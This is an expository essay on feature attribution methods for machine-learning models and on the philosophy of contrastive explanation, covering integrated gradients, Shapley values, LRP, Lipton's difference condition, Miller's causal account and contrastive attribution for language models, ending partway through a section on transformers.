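# Contrastive Explanations of Model Outputs and the Question of Circularity in Feature Attribution

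## What does a feature attribution compute?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. A feature is one part of the model's input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence, or a column in a table of loan applicants. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the picture or text. These techniques exist because a neural network computes its predictions from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell the reason for a prediction by reading the weights directly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied one such method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found the scores concentrated on a few pixels that seemed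 to be lesions. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and developers have proposed attribution methods as a way to write those notices (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

Contrastive explanations address the narrower question of why the model produced one output (the fact) rather than a particular other one (the foil), such as "greyhound" rather than "whippet". Both kinds of explanation are constructed after the model has answered. Critics object that working backwards from an answer is circular, because the explanation presupposes what it should explain. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what these methods calculate.

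### Logits and probabilities

A classifier is a function. It takes an input $x$ made of features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and returns one raw score, the logit, for each output it can give: $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every number positive, then divides by the total so that they add up to one. If a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 3, "fox" 1 and "dog" 0, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 therefore give exactly the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0.

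A language model is the same kind of function with a much longer list of outputs. Its outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit as a candidate for the next position in the text. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, accordingly writes the probability of a whole reply to a prompt $x$ as a product with one factor per token. For a reply of three tokens it is

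$$P(y_1, y_2, y_3 \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

so every factor after the first depends on the tokens already written. A classifier makes one prediction per input. A language model makes one per token, each with its own full set of logits, so anyone who wants to explain a reply has to decide which prediction to explain.

### The recipe

Nearly every attribution method starts with a target output $c$, takes its score $S_c(x)$, and computes how much each feature contributed to that score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) represents these contributions as a list $R_1^c, \dots, R_N^c$, where the superscript $c$ marks the target.

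*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced an early feature attribution method for deep image classifiers. It starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a linear function can approximate it. In that approximation, the weight of pixel $i$ is the gradient $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the target's score rises as the pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay fixed. One backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel.

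The score can be either the logit or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues used logits. When they generated artificial images to represent a class, they noticed that an optimiser can raise the class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits, and they wanted the result to concern the chosen class alone. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, also uses logits by default, because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' logits.

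*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) adds an arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit of a classifier. Softmax cancels $g$, so the model's predictions stay the same on every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Two models with identical predictions can therefore produce quite different heat maps for the same target, and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". The difference between two logits is unaffected because subtraction removes $g$, which is one good reason to consider contrastive attribution. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that ordinary trained networks have orderly gradients, and most of their paper tries to explain why.

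### Five standard methods

**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

$$R_i^c = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies the slope of the target's score with respect to a feature by the feature's value. It takes very little compute, but it fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the method assigns no credit to the function's only feature.

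**Integrated gradients**, their remedy, measures the slope at many points on the way to the input. It needs a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference input meant to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation:

$$R_i^c = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

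This is the average slope along the straight line from baseline to input, times the distance the feature travelled. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the journey and 0 for the rest, so the average is ½, the distance is 2, and the feature gets a score of 1. That is the whole change in the function, and it is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

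$$\sum_i R_i^c = S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$$

The attribution scores add up to the difference between the target's score at the input and its score at the baseline. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of it.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the toy score $x_1 x_2$, which is high only when both features are present, at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions satisfy completeness, but they differ because each implicitly compares the input with a different baseline.

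**Erasure**, also known as occlusion, needs no gradients. Remove a feature, run the model again, and record the drop:

$$R_i^c = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words, to single dimensions of word vectors and to units inside the network. It also looked for cases where a removal improves the model's decision, a sign that the model was relying on the wrong thing. Erasure is the easiest of the five methods to understand, but its weakness is that it removes features one at a time. In the toy score $x_1 x_2$, deleting either feature reduces the score to zero, so each gets full credit and the credits add up to 2 for a score of 1. When two words make the same point, deleting either one changes little, so both look unimportant. Removing features in groups helps, but Ancona and colleagues show that the attribution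 map then depends on the size of the patch removed.

**Shapley values** deal with this by trying every combination. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate:

$$R_i^c = \sum_{A \not\ni i} \frac{|A|! \, (N - |A| - 1)!}{N!} \left[ v_c(A \cup \{i\}) - v_c(A) \right]$$

Here $A$ ranges over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $v_c(A)$ is the target's score when only the features in $A$ are present. If the features are added one at a time in random order, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added. These values are complete too. With $N$ features there are $2^N$ combinations, so beyond about twenty features software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

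The formula also requires a definition of "absent". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes two options and objects to both. Filling in the missing features with values that fit the known ones may give credit to a feature the model never uses, merely because it is correlated with one the model does use. Filling them in without regard to the known ones makes the model score inputs unlike anything in its training data.

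Two complete methods can give different attributions even with the same baseline. For the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the feature that sets the minimum, while Shapley values give ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

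**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) works backwards through the network. At the output it assigns the target's unit a relevance equal to $S_c(x)$ and gives every other output zero. Each unit $j$ then passes its relevance down to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} z_{ji'}} \, r_j$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The relevance that reaches the input features is their attribution. If the layers add no constants of their own, nothing goes missing on the way and the scores sum to $S_c(x)$.

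Whether LRP gives equivalent networks the same scores depends on the variant of LRP and the network. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function but receive different LRP scores, while Sarpong and Commey say that LRP's standard rules treat such networks alike on some architectures. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common form of the rule reduces to gradient times input on networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU (which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), and gradients depend only on the function a network computes. Other rules and other networks have no such guarantee.

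These methods are all still in use. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes gradient times input and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, in its comparison, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to diagnose language models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks. However, the methods do not agree very well. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

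### The target is an argument

All five methods need a target $c$, which the user supplies because none of the methods determines it. Four of the formulas include $c$, and LRP uses it in its first step, which gives that output's unit all the relevance. In Interpreto, the function that computes an attribution accepts a parameter named "targets", and Poché and colleagues recommend that users first generate the text they want to explain and then pass it in. One of their demonstrations runs a six-way emotion classifier on a sentence that begins "We are thrilled". The model predicts joy, mostly because of "thrilled", but the code requests attributions for all six emotions and gets six sets of word scores, including sets for anger and fear.

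Conventions for choosing the target vary. Simonyan and colleagues drew their maps for the class the network ranked highest, as did Sundararajan and colleagues for their image network, while Ancona and colleagues describe the usual target as the correct class. The two conventions pick the same target when the network classifies the image correctly. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a photograph of an octopus that a network labels "eel" with 70 per cent probability. Heat maps for "eel" and "octopus" are equally easy to compute, but the first shows which pixels matter to the "eel" score and the second shows which matter to the "octopus" score.

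The suspicion of circularity starts with the fact that an attribution method returns a full set of scores whether the model gave an output a probability near one or near zero, and no step of the calculation checks which. Somebody who sees a heat map for "joy" therefore learns first that somebody asked about joy, which the model may have rated very unlikely.

### Faithful and plausible

A heat map can be good in two unrelated ways that are often confused. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does on the input in question, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the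 judge will rely on reasoning the model never used, which would do more harm than an obviously bad explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system to show that an explanation's usefulness is not evidence of its faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg would also keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests altogether, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

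It is also a mistake to reject a map because it looks implausible. *Saliency Maps* shows a dog sitting behind a book, which the network labels "greyhound" with 35 per cent probability. One popular method, Grad-CAM, highlights only the book. A book is not a sensible reason to answer "greyhound", but the network may still have used it, and there is no ground truth to check the map against. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

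Feature attribution may be circular in several ways, and addressing one does not resolve the others. The user specifies the output before the method runs, so the explanation may assume what it should explain. In a contrastive explanation, someone chooses the foil after seeing the model's answer. An explanation made from the output may reveal it, so that a reader can guess the answer from which features the method selected, regardless of their content. A language model's output also becomes its input, since the model uses each token it writes to predict the next. The usual test of an attribution deletes the highest-ranked features and measures how much the target's score falls, which may do little more than repeat the method being tested.

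## What are we asking when we ask why one thing happened rather than another?

An attribution method will explain any output the user names without requiring the user to specify the alternatives. Ordinary why-questions often leave out the alternatives too. In an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that is where the money is. As Gijsbers (2018) recounts in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, Sutton correctly explained why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

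### Contrast classes

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a theory on this kind of ambiguity. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that three things determine which question somebody has asked:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact that puzzles the questioner. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the questioner wants. In "Why is this conductor warped?", the contrast might be with a different conductor that is straight, or with this one's earlier shape. The questioner may want the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that allowed it, such as a strong magnetic field, or the bend's function in the power station. The questioner assumes that the topic is true and the rest of the contrast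 class is false.

Van Fraassen holds that a good answer favours the topic over the rest of its contrast class, and that it can do this while making the topic less likely. In his illustration, an event and nine rivals each begin with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the event's probability to 0.090 but cuts each rival's to about 0.00001, so the event is now far more likely than any of them. The missing probability has to go to outcomes outside the contrast class. Similarly, evidence against "whippet" may lead a classifier to favour "greyhound" over it while making a third breed the most likely answer.

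The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* reports Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's objection that van Fraassen's theory does not restrict the relevance relation $R$. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and then explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules such relations out, but then his theory takes its standard of relevance from science instead of supplying one. A contrast class fixes the alternatives but does not determine what counts as a reason for the fact over the foil.

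### Three accounts of "rather than"

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, looks for a standard that covers causal explanations. Every event has many causes, and people cite different ones. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Lipton suggests that they have different foils in mind. The drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the inadequate reserves may explain why the famine is in India rather than in other countries.

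A foil may be incompatible with the fact, as when we ask why one runner rather than another won a race, or compatible with it, as when we ask why a famine occurred in India rather than elsewhere, since famines could occur in both places. Lipton uses both kinds to test the existing accounts.

The exclusion model, drawn from Dennis Temple, has two steps: explain the fact, then observe that the foil could not have happened as well. Suppose that Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from having it too, so the second step fails, yet there may still be a good explanation, namely that only Smith had untreated syphilis. The model also implies that whatever explains why Johnson rather than Christie won a race must explain why Johnson rather than Williams won, because Johnson's victory ruled out both. But suppose the race took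 place at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie. Then the altitude explains why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won.

David Lewis says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. This correctly rules out the altitude as an explanation of why Johnson beat Williams, because it would also have helped Williams to win. Lewis's own example was his 1979 visit to Monash University in Australia rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains the choice because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but his wish to be among friends does not, because he had good friends in both places.

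Lipton objects that Lewis's test is too easy to pass. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still pass, because it caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's. But it would not explain why only Smith fell ill. By the same test, India's lack of food reserves would explain why India rather than Egypt had a famine, even if Egypt had no reserves either. And if both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass, because it would not have taken him to Oxford. Lewis could switch from particular causes to types of cause, but that makes the test too strict. An invitation would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so the Monash invitation would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, even if Oxford had not invited him.

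Lipton's own proposal, the difference condition, follows John Stuart Mill's method for discovering causes, which compares a case where the effect happens with a similar case where it does not. To explain why P rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Smith's syphilis qualifies if Jones had none, and the Monash invitation does if Oxford did not send one. Johnson's steroid use explains why he beat a clean runner, but not why he beat one who was also taking steroids.

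The table applies all three accounts to these cases.

| Proposed explanation | Is it a good one? | Exclusion model | Lewis | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith rather than Jones has paresis: only Smith had syphilis | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The same, but both men had syphilis | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford: only Monash invited him | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
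| The same, but both universities invited him | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| He wanted to be among friends, and had friends at both | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Lipton admits that the difference condition is too simple. He has no general rule for what counts as a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. Real cases usually contain several differences, some of which work against the outcome. The condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is only one thermometer, and the fall never happened. The question "Why did the network answer 'greyhound' rather than 'whippet' for this photograph?" is more like the thermometer case than the case of Smith and Jones, because the network ran once, on one photograph, and gave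 one answer.

### What a foil adds

If people who ask "why P rather than Q?" want to know what made the difference between P happening and not happening, they could apparently just ask "why P rather than not P?" Lipton thinks this question is usually too indeterminate to answer. It concerns how earlier events would have differed if a later one had turned out differently, and such backward reasoning is much vaguer than forward reasoning. For example, if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit, but if it had not lit, it is unclear whether anybody would have struck it.

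Lewis held that in backward cases the past would have been exactly as it was, and a small miracle would have produced the different outcome. Lipton rejects this rule because it makes the laws of nature absurdly fragile. The rule also conflicts with Lewis's own account of contrasts, which depends on what would have caused him to go to Oxford. If he had gone there partly to see friends, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets beforehand.

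A foil reduces the vagueness in two ways. First, it replaces "not P" with one particular way for P to fail, which Garfinkel called a "limited negation". Johnson could have lost the race in countless ways, and stipulating that he lost to Christie leaves us much less to imagine. Second, the foil fixes whatever history it shares with the fact. If India had not had a famine, the rains might have come, or the government might have stored enough food. When we compare this year with other years in which the stores were just as low, we hold the stores constant, and the drought remains as the difference. When we compare India with other countries that suffered the drought, the difference is the low stores. We don't need to know what the shared history contains, because asking why Smith rather than Jones fell ill sets aside everything the two men have in common, including things nobody has discovered.

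Lipton shows the practical value of contrastive explanation with a car that belches black smoke. Even if God gave the owner a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine, it might not help much, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of those could stop the engine from working. The owner would do better with an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A heat map of everything that raised the "greyhound" score has the same drawback for someone who can already see that the animal is a dog.

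### Can we do without the contrast?

Several philosophers deny that "rather than" introduces anything new, and Gijsbers reviews their proposals. Temple and Carroll treat "why P rather than Q?" as "why P and not Q?", which we answer by explaining both P and not-Q. Ruben adds that P and not-Q must be relevant to each other, for instance because P prevented Q. Strevens requires a causal explanation of P and a model of the most likely way Q could have come about, and every actual event that conflicts with the model must be a cause of P. On each of these views, anyone who explains why P rather than Q has also explained P.

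In a later book, Lipton gives a counterexample about going to the theatre. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out. If he is right, a contrastive question can be easier to answer than the plain one, so answering it cannot require answering the plain one. Carroll replied that the preference does explain the visit. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept and gives the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. This may explain why he prefers the knife to the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

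The reductionists' best defence is Hitchcock's proposal that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P, given that either P or Q is true. If we may assume that Lipton was going to one of the two plays, his taste in drama is enough to explain his choice. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, thought that this proposal undermined reductionism, because a plain why-question does not let us assume "P or Q", so the contrast contributes something. In the 2018 paper he decided that the remaining disagreement was verbal. He now describes a contrastive explanation as the part of the full explanation of P that separates P from Q. Nobody gives the full explanation, which would include the event's entire causal history.

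Gijsbers also reads "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" as two questions, why Smith fell ill and why Jones did not, whose answers happen to rest on the same generalisation about syphilis, whereas "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" is a single question with a single answer. If he is right, the paresis case is weaker evidence against Temple and Lewis than it looks. The race and the double invitation still count against them, because only one of the outcomes could happen there.

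Gijsbers also argues in his thesis that the answer to a why-question contains a contrast, so that a complete explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". Adam ate the apple (rather than leaving it) because he was hungry (rather than not hungry). The two contrasts have to match. If the question is why Adam rather than somebody else ate the apple, we have to answer that he, rather than the others, was hungry, not that he was hungry rather than full. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients already include a contrast in the answer, because they measure the input against a baseline. A foil adds a contrast to the question. Choosing either the foil or the baseline therefore does not determine the other.

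### A classifier as a causal model

Miller, a computer scientist, turned the difference condition into a formal definition in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). His earlier survey of more than 250 papers on how people explain things to one another, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), contains an example of a shared cause. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

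The formal definition keeps two questions apart:

$$\text{Why } (M,u) \models P \text{ rather than } Q?$$

$$\text{Why } (M,u) \models P \text{ but } (M',u') \models Q?$$

Here $M$ is a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that computes its value from the others. The context $u$ supplies the values that come from outside the model, and $\models$ means that a statement holds in that situation. "Why P rather than Q?" is about one situation, in which P happened and Q did not. Miller calls "Why P but Q?" a bi-factual question. It is about two actual situations, with P in one and Q in the other.

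The worked example is an imaginary classifier of small creatures that uses five features of an image:

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The classifier returns the output whose row matches all five values, or "unknown" if no row does. Miller takes the definition of a cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of values is a cause of an output if the values and the output both actually occur, the output would have been different with other values in their place, and no smaller set meets those conditions. Suppose the classifier is given an image of a bee. If we change the number of legs from six to eight and leave the other values alone, the output becomes "unknown", so having six legs is a cause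 of "bee". The same is true of the other four features, so the plain question "why bee?" has five equally good answers. Erasure could not rank them either, since the output "bee" disappears whichever feature we change.

A contrastive cause is a pair. One half contains causes of the actual output, and the other contains different values of the same features that would have caused the foil in some hypothetical situation the model allows. The halves cannot share any value (the difference condition), and the pair must be as large as these rules permit. To explain "bee" rather than "fly", we compare the two rows and leave out six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, because they appear in both. The explanation is that the bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly would have no stinger and two wings. If the foil is "beetle", the explanation includes the number of eyes, because a beetle in this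 table has two.

Suppose someone asks why the classifier called one image "bee" and another "fly". The answer cites the same features, but nobody has to imagine a fly, because the other image supplies the values. Bi-factual questions differ more from counterfactual ones when the model has changed. If developers retrain a classifier and its answer to an old image changes, every feature of the image is the same as before, and the explanation may lie in the model's equations. Someone who expected two different images to get different outputs can also ask why they got the same one. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed such questions, but there was some demand for it. In a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in intensive care, clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar complaints whose diagnoses sometimes differed.

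The example also supplies an argument against Temple's reduction. Somebody who knows only that the creature has four wings cannot explain why the output is "bee", but can explain why it is "bee" rather than "fly". (Miller concedes that in a table this small one could work out the other features from the wings, but that is an accident of the example.) The formal treatment does partly support the reductionists, however. *Contrastive Explanation* includes a proof that the contrastive causes of "P rather than Q" match the ordinary causes of P, assuming that exactly one of P and Q is true. If every image must show a bee or a fly, the number of legs cannot vary, and only the stinger and the wings can account for the output. This is very close to Hitchcock's proposal that an ordinary why-question is enough, provided that the questioner may treat the foil as the only alternative.

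On this account, a cause counts as an explanation only if the questioner does not already know it. The classifier labels an image of a seven-legged spider "unknown" rather than "spider" because it requires a spider to have eight legs. There is no reason to mention the eyes to a questioner who already knows how many there are.

Miller says that nobody can prove such a definition correct, and argues only that it is consistent and has the properties philosophers expect. The definition also relies heavily on a tidy table, in which each feature either matches a row or does not. In a neural network, nearly every pixel affects both the "greyhound" logit and the "whippet" logit by some amount, so hardly any feature belongs wholly to the shared history or wholly to the difference. Several differences that work against each other, a problem Lipton left unsolved, are then the normal case, and a list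 of differences also needs a measure of how far each one favours the fact over the foil.

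## How is an attribution turned into a comparison between two outputs, and does that help?

Logits supply such a measure. If we divide the softmax probability of the fact $P$ by that of the foil $Q$, the denominator they share cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$S_P(x) - S_Q(x) = \ln \frac{p_P(x)}{p_Q(x)}$$

To make an attribution contrastive, we replace the target's score with the log-probability of the fact minus that of the foil, and run the method as before. A difference of 1 means that the model gives the fact about 2.7 times the probability of the foil, and a difference of 0 means that the two are equally probable. Each feature's score estimates how far it pushed the model towards the fact and away from the foil.

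*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapts three attribution methods to compare two outputs. A language model's next word has to have the right part of speech, grammatical form and meaning, and a plain attribution merges the evidence for all three. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", plain gradient times input gives most of the credit to "from", the word just before. "From" is a good reason to expect a verb ending in "-ing", but no reason to expect "barking" over "crying" or "walking". In the contrastive version, "dog" counts in favour of "barking" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" does when the alternative is "walking".

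A language model receives each word as a vector $x_i$, so the gradient for a word is also a vector. Gradient norm, the first of the three methods, sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the table, $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with word $i$'s vector set to zero.

| Method | Plain score of word $i$ | Contrastive score of word $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \partial S_P / \partial x_i \rVert_1$ | $\lVert \partial (S_P - S_Q) / \partial x_i \rVert_1$ |
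| Gradient times input | $x_i \cdot \partial S_P / \partial x_i$ | $x_i \cdot \partial (S_P - S_Q) / \partial x_i$ |
| Erasure | $S_P(x) - S_P(x_{\neg i})$ | $[S_P(x) - S_P(x_{\neg i})] - [S_Q(x) - S_Q(x_{\neg i})]$ |

For gradient times input and erasure, the contrastive score equals the plain score for the fact minus the plain score for the foil. The same holds for integrated gradients and Shapley values if both outputs use the same baseline. Gradient norm is different because absolute values discard the direction of an effect. Suppose that increasing one number in a word's vector raises the fact's logit at a rate of 3 and lowers the foil's at the same rate. Both norms are 3, so their difference is 0, but the norm of the difference is 6. The gradients therefore have to be subtracted before taking the norm. Even then, gradient norm does not show whether a word favours the fact or the foil.

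LRP can compare two outputs with one change, which is to start its backward pass from the difference between their logits. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) do this in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* does the same and found the results informative for some language-model failures but not all.

### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier has two features, fur and snout, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and three outputs with these logits:

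$$S_{\text{dog}} = 3\,\text{fur} + 2\,\text{snout}, \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = 3\,\text{fur}, \qquad S_{\text{car}} = 0$$

An image with both features gets logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "car", so the probabilities are about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. The model is linear, so gradient times input and erasure give the same attributions. The plain attribution for "dog" is 3 for fur and 2 for snout. For "dog" rather than "cat", it is 0 for fur and 2 for snout, because fur raises both logits equally. For "dog" rather than "car", it is the same as the plain attribution, because neither feature affects the "car" logit.

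Subtracting 4 fur from every logit changes the logits at this image to 1, −1 and −4 but leaves the probabilities the same for every image.

| Question | Original model (fur, snout) | After subtracting 4 fur from every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Why "dog"? | 3, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Why "dog" rather than "cat"? | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Why "dog" rather than "car"? | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

Fur now appears to count against "dog", although the two models behave identically. The contrasts are unchanged. This is an instance of Srinivas and Fleuret's general result on adding the same function to every logit. In the original model, the plain attribution matched the contrast with "car" only because the "car" logit happened to be constant.

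*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem in VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. An alteration to the network badly distorted the heat maps computed from its logits but did not change its predictions or the heat maps computed from its probabilities.

Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest why ordinary networks nevertheless have orderly gradients. A logit can be read as measuring how typical an image is of a class, according to a model of images implicit in the classifier. When they trained networks to bring this implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, the gradients became more orderly, and when they pushed it further away, the gradients became less so. On this reading, a plain "dog" map shows what makes the picture typical of dogs, and much of that may be equally typical of cats.

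### Comparing with every other output

Attributing the probability instead of the logit also removes the problem, and it turns out to be a contrast as well. Wang and Wang proposed a weighted contrast for image classifiers in 2022, which subtracts from the fact's attribution a weighted average of the attributions of all the other outputs:

$$R_i^P - \sum_{Q \neq P} \alpha_Q R_i^Q, \qquad \alpha_Q = \frac{e^{S_Q}}{\sum_{k \neq P} e^{S_k}}$$

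The weight $\alpha_Q$ is the probability that softmax would give $Q$ if the fact were not an option. For most gradient-based methods, the weighted contrast equals the attribution of the fact's probability, up to a scaling factor. In the toy classifier, "cat" gets a weight of 0.95 and "car" 0.05, so the weighted contrast is about 0.14 for fur and 2 for snout. Explaining the probability of "dog" is nearly the same as explaining why the answer was "dog" rather than "cat", the only serious alternative.

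Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. Using nine networks, they first made tiny changes to ImageNet pictures in the direction each explanation indicated. Following the plain gradient raised the target class's logit, while following the weighted contrast, or a contrast with only the strongest rival class, raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy.

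In a second experiment they used a network that identifies 200 species of bird, and chose pictures where the runner-up species had a probability above 10 per cent. They kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map credited to one species and blurred the rest. The top species began with 71 per cent of the two leading species' combined probability, which rose to 75 per cent with the plain map and 86 per cent with the weighted one. The difference between the maps was larger for the runner-up, whose share rose from 29 per cent to 46 with the plain map and 76 with the weighted one. The weighted maps therefore located regions that could change the network's answer. The plain Grad-CAM maps for the two species were nearly the same, differing mostly in intensity.

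The test favours the weighted method because the test measures relative probability, which is close to what that method attributes. Eriksson and colleagues also could not reproduce the look of the original heat maps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, perhaps because the original paper did not describe its plotting method.

### Splitting the difference inside a network

One can also compare two outputs using the network's own arithmetic, without adapting an existing method. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds something to it. At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary to get that word's logit. The final vector is the sum of what the layers added, so each logit, and the difference between any two logits, is also a sum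 of the layers' contributions.

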